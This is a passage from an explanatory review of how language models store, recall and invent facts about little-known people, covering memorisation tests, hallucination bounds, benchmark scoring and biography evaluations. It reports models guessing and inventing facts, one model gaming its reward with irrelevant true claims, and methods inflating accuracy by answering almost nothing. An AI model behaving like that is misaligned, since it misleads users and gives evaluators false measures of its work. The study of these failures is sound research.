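A model may have learned something about a person even if the right answer isn't its top choice. Staufer (2025) developed a test for such traces in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, prompted by the legal right of people in the EU to have their personal data erased. Staufer sampled 200 people from Wikidata, half with high web presence and half with low, judged by page views, article length and the number of languages in which they had an article. The test covered occupation, language, birthplace, gender and citizenship in 15 models of 410 million to 70 billion parameters. For each fact, it compared the true value with 100 values taken from other people, such as other towns for birthplace.

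A plain comparison would favour common values, because "London" is a likely birthplace for almost anyone. Staufer corrects for this with a score. If N is the model's penalty for a sentence that links a name to a value v, then

s(h, v) = [N(h₀, v) − N(h, v)] − α · [N(h₀, v) − average of N(h̃, v)].

Here h is the real name, h₀ is a generic subject such as "This person", and h̃ stands for jumbled versions of the name, such as "Enaj Doe" for Jane Doe. Staufer sets α to 1, in which case the two generic terms cancel and the score becomes

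s(h, v) = average of N(h̃, v) − N(h, v).

The score therefore measures how much more likely a value becomes when the model is given the real name instead of a jumbled one. Suppose a model's penalty after jumbled names is 9 for "Kendal" and 4 for "London", and after "Ottilie Brandreth" it is 7 and 3.8. Kendal scores 2 and London 0.2, so Kendal ranks first. However, the model still gives London a much higher probability and would answer "London" if asked. A fact that passes this test has left a trace in the weights, but the share of facts that pass isn't the share of questions the model would answer correctly.

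All the models had memorised substantially more about the well-known people. Llama 3.1 8B had memorised 38.8 per cent of the facts about them and 22.4 per cent of those about the lesser-known group. For a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, the figures were 29.0 and 13.5 per cent. For one with 24 billion, they were only 19.4 and 6.9 per cent, and it had memorised nothing about 46 of the 100 lesser-known people. Staufer suspects that its developer filtered or deduplicated the training data.

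These figures depend heavily on the scoring rule. Staufer wrote each fact in 11 different wordings and counted it as memorised only if the true value ranked first in all of them. Under a lenient rule that requires only one success in 11, the result for Llama 3.1 8B on the well-known people rises from 38.8 per cent to above 80 per cent. Staufer suggests that the lenient rule may be closer to the test in EU law, which is whether someone could retrieve the data by reasonably foreseeable means. But a model that ranked 101 candidates at random would also satisfy the lenient rule about 10 per cent of the time, assuming the 11 attempts were independent.

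Some of these facts, such as gender and citizenship, are also easy to guess from a name, as nationality was in Wei and colleagues' experiment. Staufer's jumbled names are meant to cancel such clues, but they may not do so completely, because "Jane" looks like a woman's name and "Enaj" doesn't. Part of the 22.4 per cent may therefore still be guesswork. Scores may also be too low. Llama 3.1 8B scored low on gender, and its chatbot version scored near zero, possibly because of safety training. The near-zero score doesn't mean the chatbot version would get most people's gender wrong.

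Adding other facts about the person to the prompt lowered the scores in Staufer's experiment, whereas fuller prompts helped the models in Wei and colleagues' experiment. This may be because Wei and colleagues' prompts repeated the training text word for word, while Staufer's combined facts from a database.

### The forecast of a quadrillion parameters

In 2022 it seemed unlikely that larger models alone would ever recall rare facts well. Kandpal and colleagues tested BLOOM models on questions with fewer than 100 matching documents and found that accuracy rose almost perfectly linearly with the logarithm of model size. If that trend continued, matching the accuracy of people who could read the relevant text would take a quadrillion parameters (10¹⁵) according to the paper's introduction, or more than a quintillion (10¹⁸) according to its main text. The larger figure is nearly six million times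 the size of the largest BLOOM model.

They didn't expect more data to solve the problem either. Making a corpus five times larger usually improved accuracy only slightly. Different corpora also covered the same facts to a similar extent, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between their counts, so a person rarely mentioned in one is probably rarely mentioned in the others.

The forecast assumed that developers would keep building and training models as they had built BLOOM. Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026) tested a different design in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*. A model with 1.4 billion parameters gave the correct atomic number for only 17 per cent of the chemical elements that its corpus mentioned least. Adding about 10 per cent more parameters, drawn from a large bank sorted by topic, raised the figure to 83 per cent. Training changes each block in the bank only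 when the model trains on text about similar subjects, so unrelated text is less likely to overwrite what the block has stored. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), lists such overwriting as one of the causes of weak recall. However, even the rarest elements probably appear in far more documents than most people do.

### What models of 2025 and 2026 recall without search

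Small models still do badly on PopQA. In *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3 8B got 24 per cent of the questions right and Qwen3-8B got 16 per cent, both below GPT-3's 35 per cent in 2022. When the researchers collected several of each model's most likely answers, the right one was among them for 49 and 37 per cent of the questions. They attribute the errors to common facts dominating the corpus. If one brand's red shoes appear a thousand times as often as another brand's blue ones, a model can lower its training loss by predicting "red" after "shoes are" and ignoring the brand. In the same way, a model could learn which birthplaces are common without learning who was born where.

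In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar shortcut when small models compared two countries by area or wealth, or two notable people by year of birth. Early in training, the models picked whichever name appeared more often in their training data, and only later did they use the true values. This bias weakened when the researchers made all the names about equally common, so the uneven mentions had caused it. When mentions were uneven, the bias never fully disappeared, and accuracy stayed higher when the right answer was the more common name.

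Model size now makes a large difference even for rare facts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on little-known facts with more than one verified account. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave the complete answer 5 per cent of the time on average, while the best model with more than a trillion parameters did so 52 per cent of the time.

The largest models seem to store many rare facts that they fail to recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article up to the point where the fact appears and checked whether it could supply the missing name, date or place. To see whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the article, and a model had to get all four right in most attempts. The results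 for Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, were as follows:

| | Least-viewed fifth of pages | Most-viewed fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled at once | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Stored facts recalled after reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% |

Similarly, the models in the invented-biography experiments completed passages far more reliably than they answered questions about them. Two of the four questions gave the later detail and asked for the name that came earlier in the text. These reversed questions were harder, and GPT-5 recalled 74 per cent of stored facts on them, against 83 per cent on questions in the usual direction. The difference disappeared when the questions were multiple-choice.

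Some of the facts counted as stored may have been guessable from the preceding text, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude such facts. Their rare facts are also not very rare, because each comes from a Wikipedia article, which other websites may have copied many times. These results therefore don't show that a model would store a detail from a single newspaper page.

Including a person's name in a question helps models more when the person is little known. *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) tested models with multiple-choice questions about actors. On little-known actors, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scored about 78 per cent when the question included the name, but 57 and 62 per cent when a description replaced it. On well-known actors, they scored 95 and 99 per cent without the name, and sometimes worked out the missing name in their reasoning first.

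Multiple-choice questions overstate what a model can recall, because the right answer is among the options. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, instead asked models to list every fact they could about a subject and compared the lists with facts taken from Wikipedia and other web pages. The researchers grouped subjects by how many statements Wikidata has about them. GPT-5.4 listed 24 per cent of the reference facts for the least documented group, 29 per cent for the middle one and 39 per cent for the best documented.

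All three models in this part of the study scored lower on people than on any of the other nine kinds of subject. GPT-5.4 listed only 13.5 per cent of the reference facts about people and returned an empty list for 32 of the 100, twice as many as for any other kind. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training makes it withhold facts about people. That can't be the whole explanation, because its score for the other 68 people works out at only about 20 per cent, roughly its score for places and artefacts even when their empty lists are counted.

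## The mathematical argument that facts seen once produce errors

A model that can't recall facts about a little-known person could say "I don't know" instead of making a false statement. Kalai and Vempala (2023) argue in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that pretraining nevertheless pushes models towards false statements, even if the corpus contains no errors. They tie the rate of these statements to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the corpus.

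### Arbitrary facts and facts that follow a pattern

Their argument covers only arbitrary facts, which no rule determines. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. Systematic facts follow rules, so a model that has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having read it. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get systematic facts wrong.

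Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to make errors on arbitrary facts that the corpus repeats. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, for example, because the training text states each one many times (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*). Titles of books and articles also tend to appear in several places, such as CVs and library indexes. Kalai and Vempala therefore conclude that the invented references that chatbots are notorious for probably have another cause, such as limited model capacity.

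Facts about people vary in how predictable they are. Brandreth's birthday is arbitrary, but her nationality is fairly easy to guess from her name. Her birthplace is in between, because a British engineer was probably born in Britain but could come from any of hundreds of towns.

### Estimating what the corpus has missed

Suppose a sample of text contains 20 statements of people's birthdays. Nine are about Albert Einstein, five about a footballer, two about a novelist, and one each about four other people. I. J. Good published the Good-Turing estimate in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. It divides the number of facts stated exactly once by the total number of statements, which here gives 4/20, or 20 per cent. This estimates the probability that the next birthday statement will be about someone whose birthday is not yet in the sample.

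To see why, suppose we remove one of the 20 statements at random. The other 19 will lack that birthday only if the removed statement was a singleton, which has a 4 in 20 chance.

The estimate divides by the number of statements, not the number of people, so it is 20 per cent even though four of the seven people in the sample (57 per cent) have a birthday stated only once. An estimate from so small a sample is very rough. With a million independent statements, it would be within about 0.6 percentage points of the true figure at least 99 per cent of the time.

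### The bound for calibrated models

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which the forecast was 30 per cent. Kalai and Vempala apply the same idea to statements. A model is calibrated if the statements it writes with a given probability, say one in a million, have that same probability on average in real text. A calibrated model could still give a true and a false birthday the same probability, as long as the average is right.

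For a model that writes without a prompt, Kalai and Vempala prove that, with at least 99 per cent probability,

rate of false statements ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements ÷ false statements) − 7/√n.

The singleton rate, or monofact rate, is the Good-Turing estimate applied to facts. Miscalibration runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the model is from being calibrated. The next term compares the number of true statements of the relevant kind with the number of plausible false ones. The last term allows for chance in a sample of n documents and is tiny for a large corpus.

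A calibrated model assigns unseen statements about as much total probability as they have in real text, and the singleton rate estimates that probability. Almost all plausible unseen statements are false, and nothing in the corpus distinguishes the true ones, so the model assigns nearly all of this probability to false statements.

Kalai and Vempala need several assumptions for this:

- The documents are independent draws from a source that does not change, and each contains at most one fact.
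- Every statement in the corpus is true.
- Plausible false statements vastly outnumber true ones.
- Given the corpus, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and equally common on average.

This version of the bound is not much use for birthdays. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound guarantees nothing unless more than 82 per cent of the statements are singletons. It works better for statements about who ate what, where and when, one of Kalai and Vempala's examples, because they have far more false combinations than birthdays do.

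Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid false statements by not being calibrated. They found that the important quantity is instead the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. Under Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions, a model that innovates will very probably write some falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated. A model that only repeated its training text would write none, but it couldn't produce anything new.

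Das and Srivastava also point out that, if unseen statements are not all equally common on average, Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as the corpus grows and eventually guarantees nothing. That left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate the errors. Das and Srivastava's own bounds do not depend on corpus size. In this framework, however, a statement counts as false if the source of the corpus would never contain it. If nobody ever wrote down where Brandreth went to school, the right answer would count as an error.

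### The singleton-rate theorem

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which Kalai and Vempala wrote with two colleagues at OpenAI, extends the argument to questions and to abstention. In its setting:

1. Each prompt, such as a request for someone's birthday, has a set of possible answers. One of them is correct, and chance determines which one, independently for each prompt.
2. The training data consist of N examples. Each pairs a prompt with either the correct answer or "I don't know", and none contains a false answer.
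3. The examples are independent draws, and the prompts that users later enter come from the same distribution. People whom the corpus covers heavily are therefore also the people whom users ask about most.
4. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of prompts that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N.

With at least 99 per cent probability, the model's error rate then satisfies

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

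E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt has, which is 364 for birthdays, so 2/E is about 0.005. The third term allows for chance and shrinks as N grows. The last term, δ, is a simple measure of miscalibration. It compares how often the model and the training data give any of the answers to which the model assigns a probability above 1/E. Saying "I don't know" never counts as an error.

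OpenAI's 2025 paper gives an example in which 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once, so that a pretrained model should err on at least 20 per cent of birthdays. That holds only for a large and well-calibrated case. With sr at 20 per cent and δ at zero, the formula gives these minimum error rates:

| Birthday examples in the corpus | Guaranteed minimum error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | none |
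| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |

The proof uses the model as a classifier of answers. In a test where half the answers are correct and half are randomly chosen wrong ones, the model accepts an answer if it gives it a probability above one divided by the number of possible wrong answers. The model's error rate when it writes answers is at least about twice its error rate on this test. If someone's birthday is missing from the corpus, the correct date is independent of everything the model learned, so on average the model misclassifies half the answers about that person. Doubling that half gives a minimum error rate about as large as the share of questions about missing birthdays, which the singleton rate estimates.

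No general argument could prove a much higher minimum error rate, because a simple calibrated learner can get close to this one. The learner memorises every answer in the corpus. For people whose answers don't appear there, it abstains at the rate found in the training data and otherwise picks an answer at random.

This learner makes no errors about facts seen once, because it has memorised them too. The theorem uses these facts to estimate how many facts the corpus lacks, and the errors it guarantees are about the missing facts. It therefore does not predict that a model will get Brandreth's birthplace wrong, since the newspaper article is in the corpus. Real models recall less than this ideal learner. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, for example, small models rarely learned facts seen eight times or fewer. A real model could therefore also make errors about people mentioned only once, beyond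 the theorem's minimum.

### How abstention escapes the bound

A model that always gives a date will be right about one in 365 of the birthdays missing from its training data. If 20 per cent of questions are about those birthdays, it will get 19.9 per cent of all questions wrong, even if it knows every other birthday. This is true whether or not the model is calibrated.

A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated. If 95 per cent of prompts in the training data are followed by a date and 5 per cent by "I don't know", δ is 0.95 for this model and the guaranteed minimum error rate falls below zero. A more useful model could answer from a stored table of facts, do sums with a calculator and abstain on everything else. OpenAI's 2025 paper uses this example to argue that errors are inevitable only for base models.

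Adding more abstentions to the corpus would not solve the problem, because a calibrated model abstains about as often as abstentions appear in its training text, not whenever it lacks a fact. Writers also rarely break off in the middle of a web page to admit ignorance. Kalai and Vempala note that a document is unlikely to continue with "actually never mind, I have no idea".

A calibrated model should at least be unsure about birthdays missing from its training data and vary its answers. OpenAI's 2025 paper describes asking the chatbot model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong.

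Models can also be confidently wrong about people missing from their training data, as in Zucchet and colleagues' small training runs. Such models are miscalibrated, which lowers the theorem's minimum error rate, but they still make the errors. Further training can change calibration. Kalai and Vempala cite OpenAI's multiple-choice tests of GPT-4, which was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after later training. They consider this consistent with their theory because later training is meant to reduce false statements.

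### Copies, patterns and real text

Real corpora contain many copies, and the singleton rate depends on whether developers remove them. Suppose the five statements about the footballer are copies of one profile and the two about the novelist are copies of one press release, while the nine about Einstein come from separate articles.

| | All pages | After deduplication |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein | 9 | 9 |
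| Footballer | 5 | 1 |
| Novelist | 2 | 1 |
| Four other people | 4 | 4 |
| Total statements | 20 | 15 |
| Singletons | 4 | 6 |
| Singleton rate | 20% | 40% |

The corpus covers the same seven birthdays, but the rate has doubled. An ideal learner would know all seven in either case, so the higher rate doesn't mean that removing copies doubles a model's errors. Any real harm would come from the model recalling facts less well after fewer exposures, which the theorem leaves out.

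Neither column fits the assumption of independent draws. The original pages are not independent because several sites copied the same text. Deduplication creates a different dependence, because whether a page stays in the corpus depends on which other pages the program has found. The 40 per cent figure is arguably the better guide to what the corpus lacks, since five copies of a profile reflect only one writer's decision to write about the footballer. But it applies only to the next original text, not to the next web page or user question.

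Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that real training data contain duplicates and are not independent samples. They argue that errors arise even in an ideal setting, so a messier one should be no better. However, they concede that real text might lower the minimum error rate, for instance because documents contain several facts.

Many facts also follow patterns that the assumptions exclude. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then tested them on results published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Training sets with more singletons led to more correct discoveries. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model would have almost no chance of writing a new true statement, because all unseen statements look alike. But chemistry has regularities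 that make some unseen formulas more plausible than others. For facts about people, the argument is therefore strongest for details without such patterns, like birthdays and phone numbers.

### Experiments with controlled repetition

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link between singletons and errors by controlling the singleton rate. They started with bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it. Each model trained on 10,000 statements drawn from film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and then generated 10,000 statements of its own. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of generated statements that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 per cent. A perfectly calibrated model should have reached nearly 100 per cent, but the bound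 subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the singleton rate.

They then fine-tuned two T5 models and two GPT-2 models on biographies of invented people. They generated 10,000 biographies, each giving a name, birth date, home town, college, degree subject, job title and employer, and varied the wording with templates. By repeating some biographies more than others, they produced training sets with singleton rates from 15.5 to 99.8 per cent. Models trained on sets with fewer singletons learned faster and wrote fewer false statements. But every set had the same total size, so sets with fewer singletons also contained fewer different people, which gave the models less to learn.

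In another test, Miao and Kearns kept the singleton rate at 27.65 per cent but repeated a random 5 per cent of the training examples ten times during the last third of training. The smaller T5 model's rate of false statements fell by about 40 per cent. In the GPT-2 models, which are built more like today's chatbots, repeating examples at the end of training increased errors, while repeating them at the start reduced errors by 8 to 10 per cent. Repeating examples at both stages made little or no difference in any of the models.

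Miao and Kearns conclude that these results challenge the assumption that deduplication is always beneficial. But the improvement was in free writing, where the model chooses its own subjects. Extra weight makes a model write more often about the facts it knows best, so a smaller share of its output is false even if it has learned nothing more about anyone else. Miao and Kearns also tested direct prompts, such as a name followed by "'s birthday is". The smaller T5 model's error rate on these stayed about the same after the extra weight was added, while a normally trained model's error rate kept falling. Extra weight on other people's biographies would therefore not help someone who asked about Brandreth by name, and might lead to a worse answer.

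They also warn that a model might bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong. The experiments used small models fine-tuned on templated text, so the results may not carry over to duplicated text in a web corpus.

### Whether evaluations reward guessing

The theorem doesn't explain why chatbots still guess after developers have trained them further. OpenAI's 2025 paper attributes this guessing to the way the field scores models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, nine were scored this way.

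The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability p of being right then expects a score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero, the score for abstaining, exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75 per cent, an error costs three points. If a model had a 20 per cent chance of being right that Brandreth was born in Liverpool, guessing would earn 0.2 points on average under the usual scoring but −2.2 under this rule.

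Kalai and colleagues tested this with four models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 4,326 factual questions. They compared each model's ordinary answers with those from a simple method for reducing errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the method cut errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the penalty for wrong answers, the method scored better for every model at every threshold tested. At a threshold of zero, where models should never abstain, the method instead picked the better of the two answers.

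Stating the rule also made the models abstain more at higher thresholds, but not enough. When the penalty for a wrong answer was three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the error-reducing method, so they would have done better by never answering. The experiment shows that scoring can discourage developers from adopting a method that reduces errors, but not that scoring caused the models to guess.

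*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the 2025 argument includes both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes of errors but does not separate them by experiment. The later tests partly address this, since the same model with the same knowledge abstained more when the question stated a higher penalty for errors. But these tests changed the prompt, not the model's training.

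*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes between using benchmarks to choose which models to release and using them as a training signal. On a test with four options per question, a random guess earns 0.25 points on average and an abstention earns nothing, which favours models that guess. Changing the scoring would affect which models developers choose, but would not replace training a model to be honest about what it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues reply in effect that developers optimise for benchmark scores throughout development, including when they choose data and algorithms.

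Developers often train chatbots on human ratings of their answers, which may also contribute to errors. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists this training as a separate explanation, because raters prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's 2025 paper, however, cites evidence that such training has reduced some false claims, including conspiracy theories.

Changing the training reward gives more direct evidence that rewards matter. The usual reward for short factual questions gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) further trained Qwen3-8B, a finished chatbot model, with a reward that also gave one point for expressing uncertainty. The original model rarely abstained, even on questions it got wrong. After the new training it abstained on 55.2 per cent of PopQA questions, mostly ones it would otherwise have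 answered incorrectly, while its accuracy fell by less than 15 per cent of its earlier value.

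## What models say when asked about little-known people

A request such as "Tell me a bio of Ottilie Brandreth" does not specify which facts to include or how many. The answer often mixes true and false statements over several paragraphs, so a single rating of the whole text shows little about what the model got right.

### Checking a biography fact by fact

In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three chatbots for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages and varied in nationality, profession and prominence. Annotators split the biographies into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and a second group checked every fact against English Wikipedia. For example, "Ottilie Brandreth, an engineer, was born in Liverpool" contains two atomic facts, and one could be true while the other is false. Two in five of ChatGPT's sentences contained both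 supported and unsupported facts.

A biography's score is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports. A model's FActScore is the average score of the biographies it wrote, so refusals don't count.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches the web | no | no | yes |
| Biographies written | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Facts per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |

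Scores fell steeply as people became rarer in pretraining text, with ChatGPT's dropping from 80 to 16 per cent. PerplexityAI's score also halved between common and rare people, although it could search the web. Kandpal and colleagues found search more useful for short questions, where it helped most on rare facts. A biography may need dozens of facts from the right pages, whereas a short question needs one. Search systems built for biographies may do better. *ADAM* (2025), a database of over four million people with its own search program, reduced false statements, especially about lesser-known people.

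All three chatbots also made more errors later in each biography. Min and colleagues suggest this is because models tend to begin with details such as nationality and profession, which pretraining text mentions more often, and because an early error can lead to others. Short-answer tests may therefore underestimate how much a model gets wrong when it writes at length.

Newer models still do worse on rare subjects, but the drop is smaller. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) applied a similar method to rivers, natural disasters and car models. GPT-5 scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on well-known subjects and between 0.50 and 0.63 on rare ones, while Llama and Qwen models scored about twice as high on well-known subjects as on rare ones. Models might score lower on people, since GPT-5.4 did worse on people than on any other kind of subject in Giordano and Razniewski's test.

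*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) seems to contradict this pattern. It examined GPTKB, a database made by asking a model for facts about one subject and then about the subjects that those facts mention. It found a "notable decoupling" between how visible a subject is in public sources and how accurate the model is about it. However, an obscure person gets into such a database only if the model mentions them, which probably selects for obscure people it knows something about. Researchers who choose the names themselves, as Min and colleagues did, avoid this problem.

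### How a model can score well by writing little

FActScore measures precision, the share of a model's statements that are correct, but not recall, the share of the available facts that the model states. A model that answered every request with "She is an engineer" and happened to be right would score 100 per cent. Min and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that abstaining presumably raised ChatGPT's and PerplexityAI's scores.

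Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, show how far this can go. They reproduced five methods for training models to make fewer false statements and applied them all to the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. To score biographies, they had a program extract the claims and check each one against ten web search results. They then combined precision P with a recall measure R = min(1, S/20), where S is the number of supported claims, in the usual average of the two:

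F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

A biography with 24 claims, 12 of them supported, has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.6, so its F1 is about 0.55. A biography with only one claim, which is supported, has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.05, so its F1 is about 0.10.

FAITH, one of the five methods, had the highest precision on biographies, at 37 per cent compared with 35 per cent for the untrained model. But its biographies were one sentence long and contained 0.4 supported claims on average, while the untrained model's contained 12. FAITH's F1 was about 0.04, and the untrained model's was 0.37. None of the five methods substantially improved on the untrained model in this comparison.

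The recall measure also has a drawback, because it sets the same target of 20 facts for everyone. If the web contained only five facts about Brandreth and a model stated all five, R would be 0.25. A fairer measure would compare the model's answer with what sources contain about that person. *Beyond Precision* (2026) takes a step in this direction by measuring both recall and precision for the 183 people in the original FActScore study.

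Declining to answer can inflate a model's accuracy score. Amatya and colleagues gave 500 short factual questions to a publicly released model trained with KnowRL. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 2.0 to 5.7 per cent, but the share it declined rose from 10 to 93 per cent, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

A model that often declines to answer may still answer questions it should decline. The untrained Llama model declined 81 per cent of 1,000 questions about little-known people, and only 18 per cent of the answers it gave were correct.

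A model can also admit that it knows nothing about a person and still score well for factual accuracy. When Amatya and colleagues asked a model trained with a method called FactGRPO about Diego Suarez, a garden designer, it replied that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. The checking program found support for nearly all of these general statements, so the reply earned 0.93 out of a maximum of 1 on the factual part of the training reward. For every method that produced long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained supported but irrelevant claims like these. Removing these claims lowered precision on biographies by 4 to 7 percentage points.

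### PersonQA

PersonQA is OpenAI's internal test of questions about people, based on publicly available facts. In the 2025 system card for its o3 and o4-mini models, a document on their safety testing, OpenAI reports accuracy (how often a model answered correctly) and hallucination rate (how often it made something up). The last column below is 100 per cent minus both figures, which should be mostly questions the model declined to answer.

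| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

The newer o3 gave more correct answers than o1, but also twice as many false ones. OpenAI attributes this to o3 making more claims overall. OpenAI also expected o4-mini to do worse, because smaller models have less knowledge of the world.

Which model is best depends on how heavily false answers are penalised. o3 is the most accurate. But if each false answer cancels out one correct answer, which matches a confidence threshold of 50 per cent in Kalai and colleagues' proposed scoring, o1 scores 31, o3 scores 26 and o4-mini scores −12. A false answer about a private person may well deserve a larger penalty, which would favour o1 further. All three models are now old, and the figures don't separate well-known people from obscure ones.

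### True facts that Wikipedia lacks

Checking biographies against Wikipedia creates a different problem for little-known people, because a true statement counts as an error if Wikipedia doesn't contain it. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported statements and found that Wikipedia didn't clearly contradict some of them. For example, annotators marked a statement that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities as unsupported because his page doesn't mention donations. The annotators had wrongly marked another 10 per cent, including a true fact that appeared on a newspaper's page but not on the page of the person it concerned.

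Amatya and colleagues measured this effect by checking the same biographical claims against web search results and then against the subject's own Wikipedia article. The untrained model's precision was 35 per cent against the web results and 14 per cent against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported, and very few that the web did not. Changing the source affected the scores more than any of the five training methods did, and it also changed the methods' ranking.

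Amatya and colleagues didn't break this result down by how well known the people were. The gap is presumably wider for obscure people, because their articles are shorter and leave out more. Brandreth has no article at all, so a correct statement that she was born in Kendal would count as false. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Llama and Qwen models scored higher on rare subjects in English when Wikipedia search results and linked pages were added to the evidence. This is what one would expect if a single article misses true facts.

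Web search misses true facts too. Two members of Amatya's team independently labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97 per cent of the web-based program's acceptances but only 65 per cent of its rejections, so the real precision of these biographies is probably even higher than the web-based figure.

Some of the drop in FActScore from common to rare people may come from the scoring method. The method can't explain the whole drop, because Kandpal et al. and Mallen et al. found a similar decline using questions with known answers.

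### Two people in one biography

A biography made up entirely of true facts can still be false if the facts belong to different people. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of Dick Hanley, a name shared by a swimmer and an American football figure. Llama 2 13B wrote that Hanley was born in 1936, which is true of the swimmer, and died in 1970, which is true of the other man. A reader would conclude that one Dick Hanley had died in his thirties. The biography still gets a FActScore of 100 per cent because Wikipedia supports each statement separately.

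Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia (4.6 on average). For every name, a search program picked five Wikipedia passages, and five models each wrote a biography using only those passages. The passages kept their page titles, which often say which person is meant, as in "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)". Four open models still tended to combine details about different people. One biography of John Hemming, a historian and explorer, included a second Hemming's schooling and a third Hemming's physics degree.

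Chiang and Lee changed the scoring to catch such mixtures. They group the facts that a reader would take to be about one person, find the Wikipedia page that best fits the group, and check each fact in the group against that page alone. Under this rule, the Hemming biography drops from 100 to 71 per cent. When human annotators applied it to biographies from two of the open models, scores fell by 8 to 16 percentage points. ChatGPT handled shared names much better. It could also write two separate biographies in one answer, as some other models did for a Mormon leader and a Pennsylvania politician who were both called Joseph F. Smith.

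These models were reading retrieved passages, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a model combines facts about people who share a name when it answers from memory. Such errors could be more common from memory, because the model has no passage title to help it tell the people apart. The risk also seems higher for obscure people, since most of what the model has learned about the name may come from text about a better-known person.

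Models can also confuse people whose names are only similar. When Amatya and colleagues asked a model for a biography of Rangi Te Kanawa, its answer called Te Kanawa a New Zealand singer, included a disclaimer that it had found little else, and then described the famous soprano Kiri Te Kanawa. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* found similar confusions in the GPTKB database, where most of the wrong values in one sample belonged to a related subject. For example, the database lists William McKinley as the representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district, but he represented the 17th.

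### Familiar names and the decision to answer

In all these cases, a model wrote about someone it knew little about instead of declining. Interpretability researchers, who study models' internal calculations, have found part of the reason.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into thousands of separate features. In Google's Gemma 2 models, they found some features that became active on names the model knew facts about and others that became active on names it didn't know, including names of athletes, films, cities and songs. In the chatbot versions, strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline questions about subjects it knew, and strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about subjects it didn't know. The features came from the base models, so the later training that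 teaches chatbots to decline seems to use a signal that pretraining had already produced.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead to a refusal are active by default, but a familiar name activates other features that suppress the refusal. The model answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names in the question about Batkin, the model answered that he plays chess.

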